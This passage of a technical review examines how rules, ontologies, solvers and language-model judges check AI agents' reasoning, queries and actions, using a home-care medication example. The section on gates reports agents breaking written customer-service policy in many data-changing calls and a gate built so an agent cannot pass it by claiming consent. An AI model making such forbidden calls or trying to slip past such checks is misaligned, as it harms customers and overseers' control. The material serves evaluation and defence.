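| 3 | 1 | `:course4` has no end date | `:course4` is current |
| 4 | 1 | `:course5` has no end date | `:course5` is current |
| 5 | 2 | Step 1; the client is Ada; warfarin is an anticoagulant | Ada takes an anticoagulant |
| 6 | 2 | Step 2; the client is Ada; ibuprofen is an NSAID | Ada takes an NSAID |
| 7 | 2 | Step 3; the client is Ben; naproxen is an NSAID | Ben takes an NSAID |
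| 8 | 3 | Steps 5 and 6 | Ada gets a bleeding-risk alert |

Ben's old ibuprofen course has an end date, so rule 1 skips it. Cleo's course is current, but paracetamol has no class in the graph, so rule 2 adds nothing about her. Only Ada gets an alert, and anyone who questions it can trace it back to two courses and two drug classes. Rule 1 makes the same closed-world assumption about end dates as the SPARQL query for the manager's question.

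A language model could also judge directly from the records. It would very likely name Ada, because medical texts often warn against combining warfarin with ibuprofen. It could also catch a case the rules miss. If staff add the anticoagulant apixaban without giving it a class, rule 2 does nothing, but a model would probably recognise the drug. However, the model has no fixed criterion for raising an alert, so it might flag Ben on one run, because two of his courses are for NSAIDs, and not on the next.

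### Deriving facts before the model asks

The engine can run first and store its eight new facts in the graph. To find out who has an alert, an agent then writes a one-line query, and the model does none of the medical reasoning. *OA-RAG* (2026) describes a system that works this way. It turns the facts that a reasoner infers from an OWL ontology into triples and lets the agent query them with SPARQL. The engine has to update the stored facts when the data changes. For example, if Ada stops ibuprofen tomorrow, it has to withdraw the facts from steps 2, 6 and 8.

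Davletiyarov, Khan and Bartolini (2026), in *Symbolic Separation*, measured how much it helps to define the relations between data sources in advance. Their data were 49.9 terabytes of supercomputer records, in nine parts with different schemas. An ordinary agent has to work out how a computing job relates to the sensors on the machines that ran it. In their system, an ontology declares such relations, and software builds a small virtual graph for each request. The model picks out the names in the question and writes a SPARQL query. Before the query runs, a program rejects it if it breaks the ontology's definitions.

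With an open model of 35 billion parameters, this system completed 86 percent of tasks that required retrieval, statistics and charts, while an agent without the ontology completed 43 percent. The comparison tested the graph and the query check together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

Prepared structure typically fails by not covering a case, as the team's previous system shows. It had answered 93.6 percent of 1,000 questions generated from ten templates, but it completed only 7 percent of the new tasks. This was partly because it wasn't built for statistics and charts, and partly because it found names and dates with hand-written text patterns. These missed "last 10 hours" because they expected full timestamps, and they couldn't connect "power consumption" to a metric with another name. Similarly, because apixaban is unclassified in the home-care graph, the query for alerts would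 run normally but leave out a client.

### Translating a question for a solver

Nobody can derive every useful fact in advance. When a question combines conditions in a new way, the model can translate it and the relevant rules into logic, and a solver works out what follows. Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, established this method. In LINC, the model writes the premises and the conclusion in first-order logic, and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. Logic-LM supports several kinds of logic and lets the model revise its translation.

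*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* gives an example that shows why a solver is useful. A park charges $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar and come in blocks of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 percent off. Visitors also pay 10 percent tax on whatever they spend. The problem is to determine whether a senior with $35.40 can visit in the low season.

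- Without credits, the cost is (37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75, which is too much.
- With 15 credits, the fee is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The credits cover $15 of it and cost $9, so the visitor spends (23.125 + 9) × 1.10 = $35.34.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted a chatbot's answer that $35.40 is not enough. The solver found the combination that uses credits. Newer models may find it too, but only if they consider credits, whereas a solver searches every combination the rules allow.

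The typical failure here is mistranslation, and *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists several kinds. A model may write one relation as both "like" and "likes", which a solver treats as two unrelated relations. It may also drop a "for all" or add a premise that isn't in the text. If a model translated the service's safety rule with "or" in place of "and", the solver would reason correctly from the wrong rule and conclude that Ben needs an alert. The verdict may not reveal the mistake, because a right and a wrong translation can lead to the same verdict (*Beyond Solver Verdicts*, 2026).

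Solvers also can't use facts that the translation leaves out. Given "Ada takes warfarin", a solver can't conclude that she takes an anticoagulant unless the translation also states that warfarin is one. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models were more accurate than solvers in legal reasoning because the models relied on unstated assumptions. The solver often found that a conclusion the model had accepted didn't strictly follow. The assumption about warfarin is correct, but a model can also fill a gap with something false.

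An and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, compared several methods on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, with three runs each. Each method was supposed to approve an answer only if it followed from the document. In their own system, Automated Reasoning checks, a model first turns the document into rules. Three models then translate each answer separately, and the system approves the answer only if the translations agree and a solver can prove the answer.

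| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Failed translations, of 1,689 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 1.8% | 14.9% | 5 |
| LINC | 0.2% | 6.6% | 696 |
| Logic-LM | 5.9% | 18.6% | 1,149 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% | |

The two older systems often produced no usable translation. Amazon's system nearly always produced one, but it approved only about one correct answer in seven. The team considers this acceptable for a bank or an airline, where the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a person.

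The paper's main figure, 99.4 percent "soundness", is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100 percent. Of the answers the system approved, 5.6 percent were wrong. The figure was 7.3 percent when Claude was the judge, but Claude approved more than three times as many correct answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. In the paper's test, which used rules that nobody had reviewed, overall accuracy was 42 percent.

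### Common sense from a language model

COSAR, the earlier hybrid, used an ontology to exclude activities that don't fit a place. *ContextGPT* (Arrotta, Bettini and colleagues, 2024) gets this knowledge from a language model instead. A program describes the situation in words, for example, that the user is outdoors in a park and moving at 1 to 4 km/h. GPT-3.5 lists the activities that fit, and the list becomes an extra input to a neural network that classifies movement data from a phone and a watch.

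The team tested this on recordings from 25 people who followed instructions and 60 people in everyday life. When labelled data were scarce, the model's knowledge helped about as much as a hand-built ontology. On the first dataset, with a tenth of the training data, the model's knowledge raised the score by about 4 percent without worked examples in the prompt, and adding examples raised it further. With plenty of labelled data, neither the model's knowledge nor the ontology made much difference. Adapting the prompt took 21 examples for one dataset and 12 for the other, and someone who doesn't know OWL could write these examples.

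The typical failure is invented background knowledge. GPT-3.5 accepted "standing" as an activity for someone in motion because the pace was slow. An ontology that defines standing as having no speed would exclude that answer every time. GPT-3.5 also excluded travel by car because the description didn't mention a car, so the researchers added an instruction to apply the open-world assumption.

A language model can also recognize activities without a trained classifier. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living* (2024) reported results comparable to trained systems on two datasets. Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Zero-shot ADL Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested the same method on data from two real homes, each with one resident, and it scored only 50 and 40 out of 100. Their improved version gives the model the last 30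 sensor events instead of the events from a fixed period. With Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, it scored 80 and 56, while a classifier trained on each home scored 85 and 67.

These averages count every second equally, so sleeping and relaxing dominate them. The F1 scores for single activities in the first home vary much more:

| Activity | Language model | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 98 | 96 |
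| Preparing a meal | 61 | 45 |
| Eating | 14 | 55 |
| Using the bathroom | 4 | 80 |
| Washing dishes | 0 | 0 |

Without labelling any data, the home-care service could therefore get a rough idea of whether Ada cooks, but not of whether she eats. Asking the model five times and keeping only unanimous answers raised the overall score in the first home from 79 to 90 and discarded 12 percent of the predictions. Agreement is still weak evidence that a prediction is right, because in that home an average of 87 percent of the five answers agreed when the prediction was wrong, compared with 94 percent when it was right.

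*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if anything was wrong in a smart home, such as a heater and an air conditioner running together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 66.1 percent of single snapshots and 57.8 percent of longer sequences. Newer models may do better. The researchers created the faults from a fixed list of patterns, so a rule for each pattern would probably catch most of them. Real homes also have faults that nobody has listed, and a model is more useful for those.

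### Rules that can refuse an action

An agent might also propose an action and leave the decision to a rule. Suppose it proposes sending Ada a reminder to take her ibuprofen. A gate, a program between the agent and its tools, finds her bleeding-risk alert and blocks the reminder.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested such a gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a written policy. The agent was a 26-billion-parameter model with the policy in its prompt. Without the gate, 66.3 percent of its calls that changed airline data still broke the policy, for example because the customer hadn't confirmed the change. The gate reduced violations to 2.6 percent in the airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent in the retail tasks. It decides in microseconds without calling a model. It accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent can't get past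 it by asserting that the customer agreed.

The gate also reduced the airline agent's calls that changed data from 353 to 116. The agent still completed at least as many tasks as before, so most of the calls it no longer made can't have been necessary. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured its own gates on the same benchmark and found no significant effect.

Gates typically fail by missing an exception. An and colleagues describe an airline policy that first refuses refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then in a later section grants them to passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The model that wrote the rules didn't connect the two sections and wrote two contradictory rules. For Ada, the missing exception might be that a pharmacist has reviewed the combination and approved it for a week.

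A gate may also have no rule for the case. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The system may approve this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Amazon's checks also only report their findings, so the application has to do the blocking.

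Mathematical proof doesn't fill these gaps. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate with a proved decision procedure, but its guarantees hold only relative to the written policy and trusted inputs. For example, a proof could establish that the gate blocks every ibuprofen reminder to a client with an alert, but not that the alerts cover ibuprofen that Cleo bought at a chemist's.

### When a model writes the rules

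The work of writing rules and ontologies held back the earlier context-aware systems, but language models have reduced it. *Soteria* (2026) used a model to help turn the written policies of three agent benchmarks into formal rules. Each policy took a few hours, mostly spent reading it and checking the model's output. A later audit still found wrongly encoded rules and missing ones.

Yu and colleagues recorded such errors in more detail. A model turned the instruction "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two lookup tools that perform the login, so no conversation could proceed. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read data. A program compared the candidate rules with the list of tools and repaired or rejected 37 percent of the airline rules and 13 percent of the retail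 rules for defects like these. In the end, only 10 of 79 airline candidates and 5 of 53 retail candidates were kept.

A stronger model still had the problem in 6 of its 91 candidates, which used an argument that the tool doesn't accept. Some rules also look sound but fail in use. When the team replayed recorded conversations through the gate in a third domain, one rule refused 95.9 percent of the calls it governed in conversations where the agent had succeeded. The service could run the same test on its own logs before letting a rule block anything.

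*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) combines such mechanical checks with a second model that compares the rules with the original text. Neither can settle what an unclear policy means. An and colleagues had a person spend several hours reviewing the rules for the airline's refund policy. Afterward, the share of correct answers that the system approved rose from 25 to 45.5 percent, and its wrong approvals fell from two to zero. The test had only 62 cases, and only about a third of them were held out from the review. The reviewer also found questions that the policy left open, such as whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund.

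Such gaps are common. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates requirements into temporal logic, which can express the order of events. The researchers removed 48 percent of the existing benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system scored 96 and 100 percent on the strictest remaining sets, so it translated well when the text was clear. For driving law, the main obstacle was a lack of vocabulary for the basic facts.

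Some of the repair work is now automatic too. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a tool that changes the rules until they pass the customer's tests, though someone still has to write the tests and know the right answers. Reading finished rules is also hard. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to rules about who may access a system. On the hardest part, a precise summary of what the rules allow raised accuracy from 39 to 93 percent.

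Models can also write ontologies, and *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) compares model-written ontologies with curated ones as checks on agents. Models have made rules much easier to write, but not to decide on or check. A current model could write the three rules for Ada's alert in seconds, but the head of nursing would still have to decide how long after the last tablet an alert should continue.

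### Will better models make hand-built structure unnecessary?

In *Natural Language based Context Modeling and Reasoning for Ubiquitous Computing*, Xiong, Bian and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing the ontologies and rules of context-aware computing with plain text and a language model. Some later evidence supports the idea that better models need less hand-built structure. General coding agents have overtaken purpose-built data agents, semantic layers no longer raise the average accuracy of the strongest models, and ContextGPT, using a model from 2023, did about as well as an ontology. In all these cases, the model could get the missing knowledge from the data or from its training.

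Others argue that organisations need explicit structure however good language models become. *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (Mantsivoda and Gavrilina, 2026) proposes that all agents in a business, financial or healthcare organisation share one explicit model of it, arguing that agents' separate representations diverge and nobody can verify them. The argument is conceptual, and the paper presents the authors' own platform, Ontobox, as an implementation. The wider case for explicit structure rests on claims about policy, audit and repeatable results, some of which have stronger evidence than others.

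The τ²-bench results show that putting rules in a prompt doesn't ensure that a model follows them. A second agent, Llama-3.3-70B, broke the airline policy in 86.9 percent of its data-changing calls without the gate and 7.1 percent with it. But both agents and the model in the supercomputer test are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these experiments don't establish how much a gate or an ontology would add to a frontier model. They do suggest that a service without a gate should measure violations again whenever it changes models.

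Auditability is a stronger reason to use explicit rules. The derivation for Ada lists every fact behind her alert, whereas a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Vatsa and colleagues found that models explain access rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. But people can also misread fully explicit rules, as the 39 percent accuracy of the study's reviewers shows.

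A rule engine gives the same output for the same facts, but results become less repeatable if a model has to translate each case into facts first. When An and colleagues required three translations to agree instead of relying on one, the share of correct answers that were approved fell from 28 to 15 percent, so the translations must often have differed. The home-care alert avoids this problem because staff already record drugs and dates in a fixed form.

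The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of structure. A better model can work out how two tables join or recognise that apixaban is an anticoagulant, but it can't work out a decision nobody has recorded, such as how long an alert should continue. Even when a decision is written down, it may be unclear whether a rule engine or a model should apply it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports encouraging results from an open model that applied a written security policy to facts in a fixed format, but still recommends keeping the policy explicit and testable, and notes that a model uses tokens for every decision.

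### What to write as a rule

Mantsivoda and Gavrilina list six conditions that make explicit structure appropriate: people can say what things exist, the concepts change slowly, norms govern what anyone may do, the current state is available to all, new kinds of things rarely appear, and the difficulty is more in reasoning than in perception. Medication records meet all six, but working out from motion sensors whether Ada is cooking fails at least the last.

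A rule is worth writing for a single decision if its inputs are already in the records, someone has the authority to define it, and an inconsistent answer could do harm. It is a poor choice if there are too many exceptions to list and test.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does Ada need a bleeding-risk alert? | Rule | The records hold every input, and a missed alert could harm her |
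| May the agent send an ibuprofen reminder? | Rule, applied to the proposed action | The answer must not depend on how the agent phrases its request |
| Does a nurse's note mean that Cleo took ibuprofen? | Model suggests the fact, a nurse confirms it, and then the rules use it | Notes are too varied for fixed patterns |
| Is Ada cooking? | Model or trained classifier, with rules to exclude the impossible | The same readings fit several activities |
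| How should staff explain the alert to Ada's daughter? | Model, using the derivation | The conclusion is settled and only the wording varies |
| Which visits come first in a snowstorm? | Model drafts a list and the manager decides | The situation is too rare and varied to write rules for |

A rule can also identify cases the other rules don't cover. The service could add one that prompts a pharmacist to classify any drug without a class. It would flag apixaban on the day staff entered it. It would also immediately flag Cleo's paracetamol, until someone classified that too.

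## Checking queries and answers against an ontology

A program can also use an ontology to check the queries an agent writes. If only courses of treatment have a `:drug`, a query that looks for a client's `:drug` is probably wrong. This check needs no language model, and it can find errors in queries that run normally. But it can also flag a correct query, and the agent may then replace a right answer with a wrong one.

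### One question, three queries

Suppose the home-care service adds these lines to its ontology:

```turtle
:client  rdfs:domain :Course ;  rdfs:range :Client .
:drug    rdfs:domain :Course ;  rdfs:range :Drug .
:start   rdfs:domain :Course ;  rdfs:range xsd:date .
:Course  owl:disjointWith :Client .
```

The domain of a property is the class of things that have it, and the range is the class its values belong to. Disjoint classes have no members in common, so the last line means that no course is a client. The ontology omits `:end` by mistake.

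A nurse asks how many clients are on ibuprofen. The right answer on 6 December is 1, because Ada takes it and Ben stopped in October. An agent might count the clients that match any of these patterns:

```sparql
# A. Gives the drug to the client, not the course. Result: 0
?client a :Client ; :drug :ibuprofen .

# B. Correct. Result: 1
?course :client ?client ; :drug :ibuprofen .
FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?course :end ?date }

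# C. Ignores end dates. Result: 2
?course :client ?client ; :drug :ibuprofen .
```

Checking query A against the ontology reveals the error. Anything with a `:drug` is a course, but the query's pattern requires the same thing to be a client, and no course is a client. A system that retries only on empty results would miss this error, because a count of 0 is still returned as a row.

A check for undeclared terms wrongly flags Pattern B, which is correct, because the ontology doesn't mention `:end`. Pattern C is wrong but passes, because each of its properties connects the right kinds of things. An agent might even respond to the flag on B by deleting the line with `:end`, which would turn B into C.

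### What the checks test

Most checking programs use some of these tests:

| Check | What it flags | Home-care example |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership | A thing in a class it doesn't belong to | `:warfarin a :NSAID` |
| Domain | A property on the wrong kind of subject | `:naproxen :start ?date` |
| Range | A property with the wrong kind of value | `?course :client :naproxen` |
| Disjoint classes | One thing in two classes that share no members | The client in pattern A |
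| Undeclared terms | A class or property missing from the ontology | `:end` in pattern B |
| Datatype | A value of the wrong type | `?course :start 2026`, a number instead of a date |

Some programs read only the text of the query. Others also run its pattern and look up the recorded classes of everything it matches.

### Why axioms written for inference misfire

The formal statements in an ontology are called axioms. In the standard meaning of `rdfs:domain`, the axiom is a rule for adding facts:

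```
IF   property P has domain C
AND  S has a value for P
THEN S is a C
```

A check uses the same axiom in the opposite direction, reporting an error if S has a value for P but the data don't record S as a C. Suppose staff record Ada's warfarin course as a `:LongTermTreatment`, and nobody has stated that long-term treatments are courses. A reasoner concludes from the treatment's `:drug` value that it is also a course, while a check reports that it has the wrong class and flags any query that matches it.

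*What Does an Ontology Catch?* calls a problem a mismatch if it is an error only on the closed-world reading. A contradiction, such as a course also recorded as a client, is an error on the open-world reading too. The paper cites 2009 work by Motik and colleagues showing that OWL axioms that look like constraints don't act as checks under OWL's standard semantics.

Missing axioms also cause problems. Few ontologies list every pair of disjoint classes, so a checker may assume that two classes are disjoint unless one is a subclass of the other. That assumption would catch the error of treating a drug as a client, but it would also wrongly reject a nurse who is a client.

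People who want constraints can write them separately in the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL). This shape, a set of constraints, covers everything that has a `:drug`:

```turtle
:CourseShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetSubjectsOf :drug ;
  sh:property [ sh:path :client ; sh:class :Client ;
                sh:minCount 1 ] ;
  sh:property [ sh:path :start ; sh:datatype xsd:date ] .
```

Each course must have at least one client, whose recorded class must be `:Client`, and each start date must have the date type. All five courses in the home-care graph fail twice, because the graph doesn't record that Ada, Ben and Cleo are clients and it stores dates as plain text. The plain-text dates are a real defect, because a query that compares them with a proper date would find nothing.

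A reasoner could supply the missing classes before validation. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft that updates the 2017 standard, allows this but doesn't require it. But if a clerk enters ibuprofen as a client, the reasoner classifies it as one and the shape accepts the entry. To catch such mistakes, the service should validate the data as entered. Shapes check stored data, not the agent's reading of a question, so no shape would catch pattern C.

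### The Ontology-based Query Check

*Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024) introduced an early check of this kind for queries written by language models. Six of its eight rules compare the query with the ontology's domains, ranges and list of properties. The other two reject a query that returns identifiers instead of readable names.

They tested it on the 2023 insurance benchmark. In that ontology, a claim is made against a coverage detail, which belongs to a policy. GPT-4 often skipped the coverage detail and linked claims directly to policies. The range rule detected this, and a template turned the violation into an English sentence. GPT-4 then rewrote the query from that sentence and the old query, without seeing the question or the ontology again. If the query still failed after three rounds, the system answered "unknown".

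With the check and repairs, GPT-4 answered 72.6 percent of the questions correctly and 19.4 percent incorrectly, and the other 8 percent ended as "unknown". The same prompt without the check had scored 54.2 percent in 2023. Allemang and Sequeda also report a larger gain, from 42.9 percent, but that figure counts only answers that were right and passed the check the first time. It would exclude correct queries that the rules wrongly flagged, so 54.2 percent is the fairer baseline. Allemang and Sequeda didn't report how many correct queries were flagged. Their employer, data.world, had built the check into its product.

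### Seven models and 4,410 answers

In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) measured how often an ontology check flags correct answers as well as how often it catches wrong ones. They generated 210 questions about the protein database UniProt from templates, each with a correct query. Seven models, from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to small open-weight models, tried each question three times, producing 4,410 answers. Of these, 3,383 contained a query that the checking program could check, and about 15.5 percent of those answers were wrong.

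The team compared several ontologies. UniProt's curators wrote and published one. A program derived another from the data by listing which classes and properties occur together at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three more from a summary of the data and some sample entries. Each time a check failed, the agent received a message about it and had one chance to answer again.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flagged wrong answers fixed | Flagged correct answers spoiled |
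|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry if the query returns no rows | 2.5% | 0.1% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 28.3% | 1.0% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Model-written, first | 6.7% | 3.2% | 11.4% | 24.2% |
| Model-written, second | 8.6% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| Model-written, third | 43.4% | 24.3% | 30.8% | 6.0% |

Only 17.1 percent of the curated ontology's flags were on wrong answers, barely better than the 15.5 percent expected from flagging answers at random. The data-derived ontology raised far fewer false alarms, and about 30 percent of its flags were on wrong answers, but it flagged fewer than one in ten wrong answers.

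The team also planted artificial faults in correct queries, such as an invented identifier or a property swapped for another, which gave them 9,753 faulty queries with wrong results and 3,630 correct ones. Checking against the curated ontology caught 60 percent of the faults, three times its rate on real errors. But retrying after an empty result caught 79 percent with no false alarms, because most of the planted faults made a query return nothing. Real errors nearly always produced plausible results.

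Orzechowski and colleagues registered five claims, along with the size of difference that would count, before running any test questions. On correct queries, the curated ontology's false-alarm rate was 8.6 points higher than the data-derived ontology's and 15.7 points higher than the average for ontologies Claude wrote from a summary with the names masked. The masking made it harder for Claude to reproduce UniProt's published ontology from memory.

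The data-derived ontology also caught 22 percentage points more of the swapped classes, properties and values, but the comparison favoured it because the team had used that ontology's list of combinations to generate the swaps. Most of the difference came from crude swaps, and the team found no clear difference for subtler ones.

They also reran Allemang and Sequeda's check from its published rules. Together, the eight rules flagged 88 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of correct ones. The two rules against returning identifiers did not suit this test, because the agents had to submit identifiers. The other six flagged 35 percent of wrong answers and 22 percent of correct ones, which is better than chance. The lighter schema check in SPARQL-LLM, by Smeros and colleagues, did no better than flagging answers at random.

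### Where the false alarms came from

Orzechowski and colleagues switched on the curated ontology's checks one group at a time:

| Checks in use | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Also domain and range | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Also disjoint classes | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Also undeclared terms | 18.9% | 16.8% |

Class membership checks caught few errors but were rarely wrong. Flags from domain and range checks were no better than random, and disjointness axioms added nothing. Checking for undeclared terms caught the most additional errors and added about as many false alarms as the domain and range checks did.

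Two annotators then examined 32 false alarms from four public graphs. They agreed that 17 came from an undeclared term, as with `:end`, and 11 from the closed-world reading of an axiom. All 32 answers were correct.

Published ontologies often don't match their own data. UniProt's ontology defines the values of one property as decimal numbers, but all 139 of them are integers. The ontology of Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, omits four properties that each appear at least 15,000 times in the data. On Rhea, the curated check flagged 23 to 63 percent of correct answers, depending on the model.

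Matching a graph's identifiers to the ontology's doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. On a private graph, 94 percent of triples used an identifier that differed from the ontology's, and the check flagged 56 to 73 percent of correct answers. After an expert spent three hours aligning 115 terms, the check flagged 70 to 85 percent of correct answers, presumably because more of the axioms then applied.

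### Errors that fit the ontology

Some planted faults changed only the meaning of a query, for example by replacing `MIN` with `MAX` or dropping a grouping. The curated, data-derived and masked ontologies caught none of these 245 faults. They also caught few of the faults that swapped one value for another of the same type, such as naproxen for ibuprofen.

Real errors were similar. Of 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, the annotators agreed that 21 followed the wrong path through the graph and 13 used the wrong filter or scope. A better ontology would have caught almost none of the 64, because the queries were valid but answered a different question from the one asked.

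Another approach is to test whether part of a query matters by removing it and seeing if the result changes. *From Graph Retrieval to Schema Realization* (2025) gives the example of a query for stadiums that hosted no concert. The query returned three stadiums with its `FILTER NOT EXISTS` line and nine without it.

This test can't detect a missing line, so it would not help with pattern C. It can also make a necessary line look useless. For example, removing the end-date filter from the manager's query doesn't change the result on 6 December.

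### Language models as judges

Unlike an ontology check, a language model can compare the query with the question. In an early test, *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), six models judged whether SQL queries matched their questions and were right only 72 to 77 percent of the time. When a query was wrong because of `DISTINCT`, they named that as the problem in at most 7 percent of cases.

A judge in daily use may be much worse than its owners assume. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) compared the pipeline's judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human labels. On a set chosen to include many disagreements, the judge flagged 77 percent of the queries that people considered faithful to the question. On a random sample, its agreement with people was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of 96 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.71, and a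 small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 0.72 at about 1/300 of the cost per call. Combining the weak judge with a strong one gave lower agreement with people than using the strong judge alone.

In the UniProt test, each agent's own model also judged the agent's answers. It flagged 40.3 percent of the wrong answers and 16.2 percent of the correct ones, so it caught twice as many errors as the curated ontology with about the same false-alarm rate. But when the agents retried using the model's reasons for flagging an answer, they corrected 40 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong.

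Sonnet and Haiku caught 98 percent or more of the planted faults, including all 41 changes of meaning they judged. One likely reason for the gap is that a planted fault contradicts a clear question, whereas a model that has misread a question may misread it again when it acts as the judge.

### What 1,000 retried answers gain

Hong and colleagues give a formula for the effect of acting on flags:

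change in accuracy = (wrong answers flagged × share fixed − correct answers flagged × share spoiled) / all answers

Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers and 250 are wrong. The rates below come from the UniProt test. The curated check flags 250 × 0.189 ≈ 47 wrong answers and 750 × 0.168 = 126 correct ones. Retries fix about 13 of the flagged wrong answers (47 × 0.283) and turn about 1 correct answer wrong (126 × 0.01), so accuracy rises from 75 to about 76.2 percent.

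| Check | Wrong flagged | Correct flagged | Fixed | Spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 47 | 126 | 13 | 1 | +12 |
| Data-derived ontology | 21 | 26 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Model-written, first | 17 | 24 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Model-written, second | 22 | 50 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Model-written, third | 109 | 182 | 33 | 11 | +22 |
| Language-model judge | 101 | 122 | 19 | 22 | −3 |

With the first model-written ontology, retries spoil more answers than they fix, although it raises few false alarms. The third improves results the most, despite raising the most false alarms. Claude wrote all three from the same material, so a builder couldn't have predicted which one would help. Some of these rates are also based on small counts. In the actual test, retries after the curated ontology's flags fixed 28 answers and spoiled 5.

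Whether a check gains more than it loses depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the other rates stayed the same, the curated check would gain more than it lost when more than 3 percent of answers were wrong. The threshold would be about 28 percent for the judge and about 50 percent for the first model-written ontology.

Retries also cost money and take time. The median retry after a curated flag used 66,000 tokens and took 46 seconds. At that rate, the 173 retries would use about 11 million tokens, or nearly a million for each correct answer gained.

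Combining the curated and data-derived checks brought no clear benefit, because it caught slightly more errors but raised more false alarms. The specific message made no detectable difference to accuracy compared with "Please re-check your answer". The team had expected both tests to be inconclusive, so either refinement may still have a small benefit.

### The same ontology in the prompt

Agents can also read the ontology before they write a query. On UniProt, the seven models' average accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher with the data-derived ontology in the prompt than with the curated one. Weak models gained the most from either ontology. Gemma 4 31B went from 15.7 percent with no ontology to 44.4 percent with the curated one and 52.7 percent with the data-derived one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed between 95 and 96 percent whether or not the prompt included an ontology. On Rhea, the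 data-derived ontology was clearly better for only the two weakest models.

Checking against an ontology catches fewer errors if the agent has already read that ontology. The check against the curated ontology caught a share of wrong answers that was 14 points lower when the prompt contained the curated ontology than when it contained the data-derived one. This is a reason to put the data-derived ontology in the prompt and use the curated one for checking. With that combination, a retry raised average accuracy on UniProt by 1 point, but on a company's graph it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B by 3.8 points.

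### Measuring a check before using it

It is worth comparing the ontology with the data first, since this requires no agent. If the home-care service loads both into one store, this query lists the properties that have no domain:

```sparql
SELECT ?property (COUNT(*) AS ?uses)
WHERE {
  ?subject ?property ?value .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?property rdfs:domain ?class }
}
GROUP BY ?property
```

Apart from standard terms such as `rdfs:subClassOf`, it returns only `:end`. Declaring that one property would remove the false alarm on pattern B.

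The service should next run the checks on questions with known answers and record the flags without showing them to the agent. It can then drop any check whose flags are no more accurate than random ones, or that finds only errors an empty result already reveals. Planting faults is an easy way to test whether a rule works at all, but it exaggerates how many real errors the rule will catch. Finally, the service should let the agent retry the flagged answers and count how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right ones it spoils. A check that finds errors well can still fail this last test, as the judge did.

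Checks can help more when the agent is often wrong. On 170 human-written questions about UniProt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only 11.8 percent right. Checking against the curated ontology caught 34 percent of the errors, and its flags were 8.7 points more accurate than random ones. On similar questions about Rhea, the flags were no better than random.

A flag can send the answer to a person instead of triggering a retry. Suppose the home-care agent answers fifty questions a day and a quarter of its answers are wrong. At the curated ontology's UniProt rates, a nurse would have to review about nine flags a day, six of them on correct answers. With the class-membership check alone, the nurse would review about four flags a week, nearly two-thirds of them on wrong answers. The nurse would be more likely to keep reading these flags, but the check would miss 97 percent of the errors.

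## Ambiguous questions and false assumptions

Checking a query against an ontology doesn't help when the question has no single right query. Suppose Ada stopped taking warfarin yesterday, and a nurse asks which clients are on an anticoagulant. According to the records, nobody is. But warfarin keeps slowing blood clotting for several days, so a nurse worried about bleeding would want Ada on the list. The agent can choose one reading, ask which the nurse means, or decline to answer.

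### Questions that no single query answers

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, sort flawed questions into four categories. Each has an equivalent at the home-care service:

| Category | Example | Likely result if the agent answers anyway |
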